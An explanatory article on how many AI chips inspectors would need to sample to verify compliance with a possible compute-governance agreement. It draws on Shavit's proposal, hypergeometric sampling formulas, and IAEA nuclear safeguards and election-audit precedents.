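# Sample sizes for random physical inspection of AI accelerators

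## What does a random inspection of AI chips check, and what would it find?

A random physical inspection of AI chips is a proposed way to check whether the owner of a large stock of chips follows agreed rules about them. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the owner's register and examine each one in person. They would check whether the chip is where the register places it, whether anyone has modified it, and whether it still runs the built-in software that the rules require. No treaty provides for such inspections today.

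Chip inspections have been proposed as a way to verify limits on AI development. If governments agreed, for example, that no one may train a very large model without approval, each would want a way to check whether the others complied. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a basic design for such checks (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind published in 2022). He observes that training a useful model and training a dangerous one require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so a government can learn very little by watching a data centre from outside. Chips are easier to check, because training at the largest scale takes thousands of them and only a few companies design them.

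### The chips and where they sit

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates chip numbers from company accounts and press reports. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and an AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading-edge chips, so a register could in principle start by recording chips as they leave its factories. The Chinese company Huawei, with roughly 6% of the chips in 2025, has a separate manufacturing chain.

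Buyers mount H100s in servers, commonly eight to a server, while most chips of the newer Blackwell generation go into racks of 72. Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects analysts' price estimates for the first version of that rack, which range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. A site with 100,000 chips holds 12,500 eight-chip servers, or nearly 1,400 racks of 72.

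Site sizes and national totals are usually given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100-equivalents as its peak 8-bit performance divided by the H100's, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is useful for questions about computing power but misleads anyone planning an inspection, because inspectors sample and handle physical chips, and a weak chip takes as long to check as a strong one.

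The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Epoch AI's overview, updated in November 2026, still gives that figure. The estimate is rough, since most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, and its totals include chips that have been scrapped and chips that customers have received but are not yet running. By coincidence, the world's chips also added up to about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips waiting in a warehouse belong on the register too, and are probably the easiest to lose.

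Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth in total 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6-fold, and the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates that comparison to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Applied to the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025, that growth gives about 31 million by mid-2026. The number of chips will have risen by less, since each new generation is more powerful. This also weakens the projection in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, of about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. It assumes that the number of chips doubles every nine months, but Epoch AI's nine-month doubling refers to the computing capacity that companies add each quarter, and part of that growth comes from more powerful chips.

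Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The best-known developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inspectors would therefore deal mainly with cloud companies, and customers' work would be running on the chips during inspections. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the United States has received 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Rules that bound only those two countries would cover roughly four-fifths of the total.

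### Three ways for a chip to fail

Shavit assumes an owner will break the rules only if it can keep looking innocent. Such an owner has three main options with a chip that is already registered. A chip that fails the check because of any of these counts as altered.

The simplest case is diversion, where the chip is gone. For example, a data-centre company registers a server with eight chips, then sells it through a middleman without updating the register. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China up to the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. These figures show strong demand for smuggled chips, but they don't measure what share of registered chips would go missing once inspections began, because no international register existed.

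Tampering changes a chip's hardware while leaving the chip in place. Suppose a chip loads firmware (the low-level software that controls the device) only if the manufacturer has signed it cryptographically. Engineers could open the package and bypass the circuit that checks the signature. The chip would then run any firmware they loaded, and it could keep reporting that nothing was wrong.

A chip with disabled firmware has intact hardware, but a function that the rules require is turned off. That function could be a log or a licence check, which lets the chip work only while it holds a current permit. Shavit's proposal uses a log. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip and copy the part of the AI model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) then in its memory. The firmware would compute a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that in practice only those exact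 numbers could produce. The moments have to be random, or the owner could swap in fake weights just before each copy. The firmware would store the hash on the chip or send it to a server that the inspectors trust, and the owner would keep the weights.

An owner can get around the logging without altering the chip's circuitry by loading older firmware that the manufacturer signed before logging became compulsory. Shavit proposes a hardware feature that blocks a return to earlier versions. An owner could also run the old firmware all year and update just before the inspectors arrive, so he suggests that chips report remotely, at an earlier date, that they have been updated. Nvidia has already used firmware to restrict what buyers can do with its chips, by limiting cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

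### One inspection, step by step

The sequence below follows Shavit's proposal, with the list and the draw set out as separate steps.

1. The owner hands over a declared list, a register giving the serial number and location of every chip. Both sides must first agree what one chip is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025, which Epoch AI reads as three million, because each package contains two pieces of silicon and he counted both. Locations can be sensitive too. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that states have accepted worse: nearly all of them disclosed the sites of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

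2. The inspectors draw chips from the list at random. All the chips on the list together form the installed base, N, and the number drawn is the sample size, n. A short formula gives n once the inspectors have decided how few altered chips they want a good chance of catching.

3. The owner gives access to each chip drawn. An inspector can travel to the data centre, which makes sense if the draw has picked several chips there. Otherwise the owner can ship the server to a neutral site, after taking out sensitive parts such as the storage drives. Shavit expects security-conscious owners to prefer shipping, because it keeps foreign inspectors out of their buildings. He was writing when the eight-chip server was standard. Removing part of a 72-chip rack probably disturbs more of the owner's work.

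4. The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one on the list. Manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where a person can read it both physically and through software. A match shows that this is the chip drawn and that the owner has not quietly sold it. Diversion comes to light here, when the slot is empty or holds a chip with a different number.

5. The inspector reads the log and the state of the firmware. A missing log, or a firmware version without the required function, exposes the third kind of violation.

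6. The inspector examines the chip and its packaging for signs of physical tampering, above all around the mechanism that authenticates the firmware.

The steps are in this order only for convenience. The result of step 5 depends on step 6, because a clean log proves nothing if someone has bypassed the chip's authentication circuit.

For sampling purposes, each chip either passes, meaning it is present and intact with its functions working, or fails. Statisticians call this an attribute test. One failure is enough to open a case against the owner, so a modest sample can provide evidence about a very large stock. The test can also err by passing an altered chip or failing an intact one.

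In Shavit's scheme, the inspector also takes away the hashes from the log. For each hash, the owner must provide a record of the training run behind it, including the data and settings. Inspectors then check that this record would have produced those weights, without seeing the confidential contents. A chip that passes every step of the inspection can therefore still reveal a forbidden training run. Missing chips and forbidden runs need separate calculations, because a chip used in a forbidden run may not have saved a copy of the weights at a time that would reveal the run, whereas a chip's absence can be detected whenever the inspector comes.

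### Why anyone should go in person

Much of this checking could happen over a network. Chips with the right hardware can produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed report of the firmware they are running, and could send it with their serial numbers and logs. Remote reports cost little and could cover every installed chip every day. Shavit thinks they may be enough to deter most owners.

Shavit's doubt concerns the few determined chip owners, such as a government with its own hardware laboratories. Specialists in hardware security generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both attestation and the signature check on firmware, and so control what the remote report contains. Physical inspection helps because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if the manufacturer has added packaging that shows when someone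 has opened it. However, Shavit writes only that it "may be possible" to detect such tampering reliably. If a laboratory learned to open and reseal these packages without a trace, an inspection would still catch missing chips but would add little to the remote report on the other two violations.

Inspectors would check a random sample because checking every chip would take too many people. Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 a year, checking 20 million chips once a year would take 20,000 inspectors.

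Even a perfectly conducted inspection would miss some violations. If the chipmaker colluded with the owner and put a hidden switch into properly signed firmware, the serial number, signature and packaging would all be in order. Shavit lists this as an added difficulty when the owner is a powerful state. Many older chips lack the security hardware that logging needs, so an inspector could confirm little beyond their presence. Shavit also accepts that some chips must be exempt for now, because scientists use the same hardware for climate modelling and other research, and no reliable method distinguishes that work from AI training.

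### Where the method comes from

Factories have long used the same statistics in acceptance sampling, where a buyer tests a random few parts from a large shipment and sends the whole shipment back if too many fail. The mathematics does not depend on why an item is bad, so it also applies when an owner cheats, provided the owner cannot predict or influence which chips are selected.

The closest model for doing this between states is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. The agency, which had 280 active inspectors in 2021, verifies these declarations by measuring material on site, checking building layouts and using surveillance equipment. When a store holds too many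 items to measure them all, inspectors measure a random sample. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of this system. An earlier version concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then tightened the rules considerably. Chip inspections would have the same gap, because a random sample from the declared list cannot include a chip that the owner left off it.

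The START treaties between the United States and Russia are a second precedent. Russia let American inspectors make random visits to its missiles in exchange for assurance about the American ones.

The closest existing practice is US export enforcement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening the rules in 2023 and April 2025 before partly loosening them later that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls within the US Department of Commerce, sends a small number of officers abroad to check whether exported goods are with the buyer and at the address on the paperwork. This resembles the serial number check but leaves out most of the other checks. The officers also usually go where something looks suspicious. Such visits may well be more likely than random ones to find a smuggler, but they give no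 basis for estimating how many chips are missing from the places nobody visited. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) offers the US government an updated playbook for preventing smuggling.

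## How many chips must be checked to find at least one altered chip?

A random sample succeeds if it contains at least one altered chip. Inspectors choose the largest acceptable chance of missing every altered chip in the stock, often 5%, and sample enough chips to bring the chance down to that level.

To calculate a sample size, inspectors must also assume a number of altered chips, M. In practice, they set M to the violation threshold, the smallest number of altered chips that matters to them. A larger violation is easier to catch, and a cheater who gets what it wants from M chips has no reason to alter more. The standard calculation assumes that every altered chip is on the declared list and that checks never give the wrong answer. Neither assumption will hold perfectly, and imperfect checks increase the required sample size.

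### Counting the draws that miss

If the owner of an eight-chip server has altered two of the chips, an inspector who checks three at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The number of ways to choose 3 chips from 8, written C(8, 3), is (8 × 7 × 6) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56, and each is equally likely. The inspector misses both altered chips only if all three come from the six intact ones, which can happen in C(6, 3) = 20 ways. The probability of a miss is therefore 20/56, or about 36%.

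Calculating the probability one chip at a time also gives 36%. The first chip is intact with probability 6/8. If it is, five of the remaining seven are intact, so the second is intact with probability 5/7. If both are intact, the third is intact with probability 4/6. Multiplying the three fractions gives 36%. The fractions shrink because removing an intact chip lowers the share of intact chips among those left.

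If two of eight chips are altered, a random sample of four would miss both 21% of the time, a sample of five 11%, and a sample of six 3.6%. An inspector who wants at least a 95% chance of finding an altered chip must therefore check six. Checking seven makes detection certain, since only six chips are intact.

For any installed base N, number altered M and sample size n, the chance of missing every altered chip is

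C(N−M, n) / C(N, n) = (N−M)/N × (N−M−1)/(N−1) × … (n fractions in all).

This is the probability of finding no altered chips under the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the probabilities of finding exactly one, exactly two, and so on. The exact sample size is the smallest n that brings the product down to 1−p or less. There is no simple formula for n, so a computer tries one value after another.

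Swapping M and n in the expression does not change the result, because the chance that two random groups of chips do not overlap does not depend on which group is the sample. In the server, the probability that both altered chips are among the five the inspector did not check is 5/8 × 4/7, which is again 36%. The swap shortens the arithmetic when there are fewer altered chips than sampled ones.

Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* calculates how many containers of nuclear material Los Alamos National Laboratory must measure to meet US Department of Energy rules. In a group of 100 containers of the most sensitive category, if 3 are defective, the laboratory must measure 63 to have at least a 95% chance of finding one of them. Multiplying three fractions, rather than 63, is enough to confirm this. The chance that all 3 defective containers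 are among the 37 left unmeasured is 37/100 × 36/99 × 35/98, or 4.8%. If only 62 are measured, that chance is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit.

If only one of N chips is altered, a random sample of n chips misses it with probability (N−n)/N. To have a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors must check 95% of the chips. A small random sample is likely to find an altered chip only when many chips are altered.

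### Formulas for a pocket calculator

A computer finds the exact answer at once, but the approximations are still worth knowing, because they show which quantities matter.

The simplest one pretends that the inspector returns each chip to the pool before drawing the next, and so might draw the same chip twice. Every draw then misses with the same probability, 1−M/N, and n draws all miss with probability (1−M/N)^n. Setting this equal to 1−p and solving gives

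n = ln(1−p) / ln(1−M/N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. No inspector would check the same chip twice, so the formula asks for too many. The error is small as long as the sample is a small part of the stock. The IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for checking traded plants for pests under the International Plant Protection Convention, accepts the approximation when the sample is less than 5% of the lot. In the eight-chip server it fails absurdly and asks for 11 chips.

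For a 95% chance of finding an altered chip, this formula simplifies to n ≈ 3N/M when the altered share M/N is small, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1−M/N) is close to −M/N. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three. A sample of this size contains three altered chips on average, and contains none only about 5% of the time. For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6, which Rivest (2006) rounds up to a "Rule of Five" in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*.

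Nuclear inspectors use a formula that starts from the altered chips and not from the draws. Each altered chip has a chance n/N of being in the sample. If these chances were independent, all M altered chips would escape with probability (1−n/N)^M, and therefore

n = N × (1 − (1−p)^(1/M)).

A technical manual by the IAEA (1982) considers a factory that stores 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. The inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg, the contents of 75 containers. The formula gives 469.87, so they check 470 containers. The same calculation applies to a chip inspection, with altered chips in place of emptied containers.

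The formula (1−n/N)^M overstates the chance of a miss because it assumes that each altered chip escapes the sample independently of the others. If one altered chip escapes, the n places in the sample are spread over the remaining N−1 chips, so each of the other altered chips is slightly more likely to be checked. This error is safe when planning a sample. However, the IAEA manual warns that using the formula to work out what a finished inspection would have caught may seriously overestimate the risk of a miss unless M is small beside N. For example, if half of 100,000 chips are altered, five checks miss them all with probability 1/32, about 3%, but the formula gives 8%.

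A small correction removes most of the error. In the exact product with M and n swapped, the denominators run from N down to N−M+1, and their average is N−(M−1)/2. Putting that average in place of N gives

n = (N − (M−1)/2) × (1 − (1−p)^(1/M)).

The 1982 manual gives this version for cases where M is not small or samples are expensive. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* (Aslam, Popa and Rivest) recommends it for election audits, in which officials recount the paper ballots from a random sample of precincts. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) includes it in a spreadsheet for inspectors of imported plants and credits a 2009 paper by Fosgate.

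The table compares the formulas for the server and two much larger stocks, using a 95% detection probability and rounding each result up to a whole chip.

| Method | 8 chips, 2 altered | 100,000 chips, 10 altered | 100,000 chips, 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (hypergeometric) | 6 | 25,886 | 298 |
| With replacement | 11 | 29,956 | 299 |
| IAEA formula | 7 | 25,887 | 300 |
| IAEA formula, corrected | 6 | 25,886 | 298 |
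| Rule of Three (3N/M) | 12 | 30,000 | 300 |

The right-hand column shows the standard example, an installed base of 100,000 chips of which 1,000 are assumed to be altered. With replacement, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299. In the IAEA formula, 0.05^(1/1000) is 0.997009, so the fraction to check is 0.0029912 and n is 299.1, which rounds up to 300. With the correction, 99,500.5 × 0.0029912 = 297.6, which rounds up to 298. The IPPC tables, which use the hypergeometric distribution, also give 298 for a lot of this size with 1% of it infested. A figure of about 300 is precise enough for planning such an inspection.

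The choice of formula matters in the middle column, where only ten chips are altered and the sample has to include a quarter of the stock. There, the with-replacement formula, which assumes each chip is put back after it is checked, calls for more than 4,000 unnecessary checks. It ignores the fact that each check leaves fewer chips to sample from, and the IAEA formula ignores the corresponding effect of the altered chips. The with-replacement formula is therefore accurate when the sample is small relative to N, and the IAEA formula is accurate when the number of altered chips is small relative to N. This is also why the IAEA formula is slightly less accurate in the standard illustration, where the 1,000 altered chips outnumber the 300 sampled ones.

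In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr of the IAEA compared sample sizes from the agency's formula with those calculated from the exact probability. In every case relevant to nuclear safeguards, the exact size was the same or at most three items smaller. They consider the exact calculation attractive where each sample is expensive. Making three fewer checks would help in a nuclear store that needs 20, but would hardly matter in a chip inspection that needs 300.

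Aslam and colleagues prove a matching result for any kind of item. Before rounding, the IAEA formula is never too small, and it exceeds the exact answer by at most −ln(1−p), which is 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. The correction halves that limit. In their tests on stocks of up to 10,000 objects, the corrected formula was never more than one too large. They suggest that lawmakers could write it into election law. It would suit a chip agreement for the same reason, since both sides could check the required number on a calculator without trusting each other's software.

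In a small stock, a threshold expressed as a share may not correspond to a whole number of chips. For example, 3% of 78 chips is 2.34. Software will accept 2.34 in the hypergeometric formula and return a sample of 56, which Wendelberger shows is too small. He instead averages over stocks with two and three defects in the right proportions, which gives 58. Averaging makes sense for containers with accidental defects, but a cheater who has to stay under 3% will alter two chips, and finding at least one of them with 95% probability takes 61 checks. The IPPC tables also round the number of infested units down, and a chip agreement should probably do the same.

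### Why the size of the stock sometimes hardly matters

Checking 300 chips is enough for a total of 100,000. Whether a total of 10 million requires a hundred times as many checks depends on how M changes as N grows.

If inspectors want to detect the alteration of a fixed share of the chips, such as 1%, each random draw has a 1% chance of hitting an altered chip, and the number of draws needed barely depends on the total number of chips. Rivest compares this to well-mixed sand in which a small fraction of the grains are black. A handful is enough to find a black grain whether the sand fills a cup, a bucket or a beach. The chips in a data centre are not well mixed, but drawing at random from the declared list has the same effect as mixing them.

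Now suppose that the cheater needs a fixed number of altered chips, say 1,000, regardless of the size of the stock. If the stock is ten times larger, the altered chips are ten times as sparse, and finding one takes ten times as many checks. Dividing both sides of the IAEA formula by N gives n/N = 1 − (1−p)^(1/M). The fraction of chips to check therefore depends only on M and p, so the number to check grows in proportion to the stock.

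The table shows both growth laws at a detection probability of 95%. The entries are exact sample sizes.

| Installed base (N) | 10% of chips altered | 1% altered | 0.1% altered | 1,000 chips altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 294 | 2,588 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 298 | 2,950 | 298 |
| 1 million | 29 | 299 | 2,990 | 2,990 |
| 10 million | 29 | 299 | 2,994 | 29,912 |

In the columns with a fixed share, the required sample levels off at about 30, 300 and 3,000 chips as the stock grows. Wendelberger found the same after extending the Los Alamos calculation from 15,000 items to 10 million. The sample stayed at 99 for 3% defects, 59 for 5% and 29 for 10%. Stock size matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the stock. With 1% of the chips altered, a stock of 1,000 needs 258 checks instead of the 299 for a very large stock, because 258 checks cover about a quarter of the chips.

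The numbers in the last column rise from 29 to nearly 30,000. If 1,000 of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 were altered, finding at least one of them would take about 60,000 checks, or only 0.3% of the stock.

The two laws are consistent. The sample for a fixed share stays the same size only because the number of altered chips that can escape notice grows with the total. If inspectors with a 1% threshold check 299 chips out of 10 million, they have a 95% chance of catching an owner who has altered 100,000, but only about a 3% chance of catching one who has altered 1,000. The IPPC describes the same effect in crates of fruit, where 1% infestation means 10 infested units in a lot of 1,000 and 100 in a lot of 10,000. It advises authorities that want to limit the number of infested units per consignment to vary the percentage with lot size.

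Which law applies to AI chips depends on what the altered ones are for. A developer who secretly trains a forbidden model needs a certain amount of computing, regardless of how many chips the rest of the world has bought, which points to a fixed number of altered chips. A fixed share suits a different aim, such as checking that an owner generally keeps its register in order. Sample sizes for AI chips are hard to compare unless it is clear which assumption each one uses, since at 10 million chips the two answers in the table differ by a factor of 100.

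For a stock of a given size, n is roughly inversely proportional to M, the number of altered chips, unless M is very small. In a stock of 100,000, reducing M from 10,000 to 1,000 and then to 100 raises the sample about tenfold each time, from 29 to 298 to 2,950. With 10 altered chips the sample is 25,886, a little less than a tenfold increase, and with one it is 95,000.

Raising the detection probability takes far fewer extra checks than lowering the threshold M. For 100,000 chips with 1% altered, the IPPC tables list 160 checks for a detection probability of 80%, 229 for 90%, 298 for 95% and 458 for 99%. Each tenfold cut in the chance of a miss adds just under 230 checks, so 99.9% would take about 685. Going from 298 checks to 685 would therefore cut the chance of a miss from one in twenty to one in a thousand. If the detection probability stayed at 95%, the same increase would lower M only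 from 1,000 altered chips to about 440. The IPPC notes that very high detection probabilities quickly become hard to achieve, which is true for a customs officer with a few minutes per lorry.

### When "check 5% of everything" is a good rule

Percentage rules are popular because they sound fair and need no mathematics, but specialists in plant inspection have been trying to end their use for years. The IPPC standard says that inspecting a fixed proportion of each lot gives inconsistent results when lot sizes vary. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual for inspectors, groups percentage sampling with methods that allow only limited statistical conclusions, and a NAPPO training module has a slide titled "Percentage sampling is not technically defensible".

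If the aim is to detect alteration of a fixed share of each owner's chips, checking a fixed percentage of them is too lenient with small owners and wasteful with large ones. Suppose inspectors check 5% of each owner's chips and want a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip if 1% are altered. An owner with 1,000 chips, ten of them altered, gets 50 checks, which have only a 40% chance of finding at least one. Reaching 95% would take 258. An owner with 10,000 chips gets 500 checks, which have a 99.4% chance, though 294 would be enough. An owner with 100,000 chips gets 5,000 checks, about 17 times as many as needed, and an owner with 1 million gets 50,000, when 299 would be enough.

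The same rule works when the number of altered chips is fixed. Checking 5% of the stock gives each altered chip a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the probability that 59 altered chips all escape is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Inspectors who check 5% of the stock therefore have a 95% chance of catching a cheater who has altered 59 chips, whatever the size of the stock. Because of the symmetry between M and n, 59 checks also give a 95% chance of catching a cheater who has altered 5% of a large stock.

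The percentage still has to come from M. At a detection probability of 95%, it is roughly 300 divided by M:

| Altered chips the inspection must catch (M) | Share of all chips to check |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A 5% sample would be far larger than necessary under an agreement meant to detect 10,000 altered chips, but weak under one meant to detect 20, because it would include at least one of those 20 only 64% of the time.

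California election law set an audit percentage without reference to M, requiring officials to recount about 1% of precincts. Both Rivest and Aslam and colleagues point out that this rate is adequate only if a fraudster has to corrupt some 300 precincts or more. They calculate how many precincts a fraudster would need from the winning margin, assuming that nobody would dare to shift more than a fifth of the votes in any one precinct. The 1% rule is therefore weakest for close elections in small counties. In a county with 400 precincts and a margin of 1%, ten corrupted precincts could have decided the result. Catching at least one of them with 95% probability takes 103 recounts, but the 1% rule requires only four, which gives a detection probability of about 10%.

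For chips, an agreement could avoid the problem by fixing M and p and calculating the percentage from them. Negotiators may still prefer to specify a percentage, because it is simple and puts a burden on each owner in proportion to its stock. This does little harm if the text also states the M that the inspections are meant to detect. Otherwise, a future round of bargaining could cut the percentage from 0.3% to 0.1%, which looks trivial but would triple the number of chips a cheater could alter before its chance of being caught reached 95%.

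### What a clean sample means

Suppose the inspectors draw 298 chips from 100,000 and every one passes. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were altered, the sample would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. This does not mean that the owner is honest with a probability of 95%. The inspectors could have calculated the 95% before the inspection, because it depends only on the sampling method and the assumed number of altered chips.

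The probability that the owner is honest also depends on what the inspectors believed beforehand. Suppose an owner either follows the rules or alters exactly 1,000 chips, and intelligence or past experience leads the inspectors to put the chance of cheating at 10%. A clean sample of 298 chips lowers that to about 0.6%. If they had started at 90%, the same sample would lower it to 31%. An inspectorate that reported "95% sure of compliance" in both cases would be too cautious about the first owner and far too trusting of the second.

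A clean sample is also weaker evidence against violations smaller than the threshold. The next table shows how likely 298 checks are to find at least one altered chip in a stock of 100,000, for different numbers of altered chips.

| Chips actually altered | Chance that 298 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 300 | 59% |
| 500 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% |

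An owner who has altered 100 chips passes inspection three times out of four. The inspectors accepted this risk when they set the threshold at 1,000 altered chips, so it is not a defect in the method. It becomes a problem only if someone later cites the clean result as proof that no chips were altered. Proving that would require checking every chip.

The IPPC standard for plant inspection states that an inspection can give a level of confidence that infestation is below a certain level but cannot prove that a pest is absent. In government comments on a draft, European reviewers asked the IPPC to clarify that "confidence" had its statistical meaning, not its everyday one. The distinction would matter even more in a dispute between nuclear powers about AI, where a clean report might become an argument for relaxing the rules.

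After a clean sample, inspectors can properly state only an upper limit on the share of altered chips. Wendelberger gives the wording that Los Alamos uses for its most sensitive material, which is that with no defects found, at a 95% confidence level, at least 97% of the population is good. The confidence level is the same quantity as the detection probability p. Inspectors who make such a statement only after a clean sample of the proper size will seldom be wrong, because a stock with more than 3% of its items defective would produce a clean sample no more than one time in twenty.

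The Rule of Three also gives this limit. If 3N/M checks are needed to catch at least one of M altered chips, then n clean checks rule out, at 95% confidence, an altered share much above 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons that a complication they have never seen in n operations could still occur in up to 3/n of them, and recommends the rule for n above 30. For smaller samples, its limit is slightly too high. The rule gives 15% for 20 clean checks, while NAPPO lists 14% for a sample of 20 from a lot of 1,000.

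If inspectors check 30 randomly chosen chips and find none altered, they can put the altered share of the stock below about 10%. With 300 clean checks the limit falls to about 1%, and with 3,000 to about 0.1%. How many chips that share represents depends on the size of the stock. After 300 clean checks, inspectors can rule out more than about 1,000 altered chips in a stock of 100,000. In a stock of 20 million, they can rule out only more than about 200,000, which would be enough for two hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. Because the percentage is the same in both cases, an inspectorate that worries about a fixed number of chips should publish its limit as a number of chips.

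Finding one altered chip in a sample of 298 proves that the owner has at least one, but it does not show that there are 1,000. The best single estimate is about 340 in the whole stock, and the result is compatible with anything from fewer than ten to more than 1,800. Aslam and colleagues likewise treat a bad precinct as grounds for a wider investigation, not as a finding that the election was stolen. After one failed check, the sensible response is to check a larger sample or the whole site and give the owner a chance to explain.

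If a draw finds an altered chip, the owner may ask for another on the grounds that the first was unlucky. The IPPC standard forbids repeating a correctly conducted sample in the hope of a different result. Allowing repeats would help a cheater with 1,000 altered chips, who passes a single draw 5% of the time. If a clean second draw could cancel a failed first one, the cheater would pass almost 10% of the time, and a third chance would raise that to 14%.

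## How small a violation must inspectors catch, and how soon?

The sampling formulas take the violation threshold and the detection probability as inputs. People must choose both, as well as how much time inspectors have. Statisticians can calculate how many checks each choice requires, and engineers can estimate what a cheater could do with a given number of chips, but how much cheating a government is willing to miss is a political question.

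### What nuclear inspectors settled on

The standard agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the IAEA to "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and to deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". It puts no number on any of these terms. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside consultants to the IAEA, proposed numbers in 1977 after several years of work (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The panel offered them as provisional guidelines, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. In an early-1980s account of its work, the IAEA acknowledged that such values "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy must also play a part.

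A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goals depend on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into finished weapon parts. The table takes the quantities and conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 glossary and the timeliness goals from an older edition, as quoted by Cochran.

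| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

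Inspectors sample containers, so they must convert these weights into a number of items. In the IAEA manual's example of a uranium store, the 1,500 kg to detect would be exactly one significant quantity if the uranium were enriched to 5%. The number of items also depends on how the material is removed. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe an invented but realistic enrichment plant with 500 cylinders, each holding 60 kg of uranium-235. A state could take 75 kg by emptying one cylinder and part of another, or by taking a little from all 500. Emptying cylinders leaves few defects to find, while taking a little from each leaves many that are hard to measure. The agency calculates the detection probability for each number of defective cylinders and plans for the lowest probability.

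The IAEA aimed for a 90–95% probability of detection, with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. It wanted the risk of being caught to be high enough that a state set on getting a bomb would prefer another route, such as openly leaving the treaty, which takes three months' notice. It admitted that it could not know how a state would judge that risk. The 2022 glossary describes a more flexible practice, with performance targets for each state. Its example of inspection intensity is a check with a 50% chance of finding a grossly defective fuel item.

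The agency relaxed the goals where it could not meet them. At a few large fuel plants, measurement errors of around 1% amounted to more than one significant quantity, so the agency raised the loss it aimed to detect to up to five significant quantities. At power reactors it could detect smaller losses than the goals required, because inspectors count the fuel assemblies and each holds at most half a significant quantity of plutonium.

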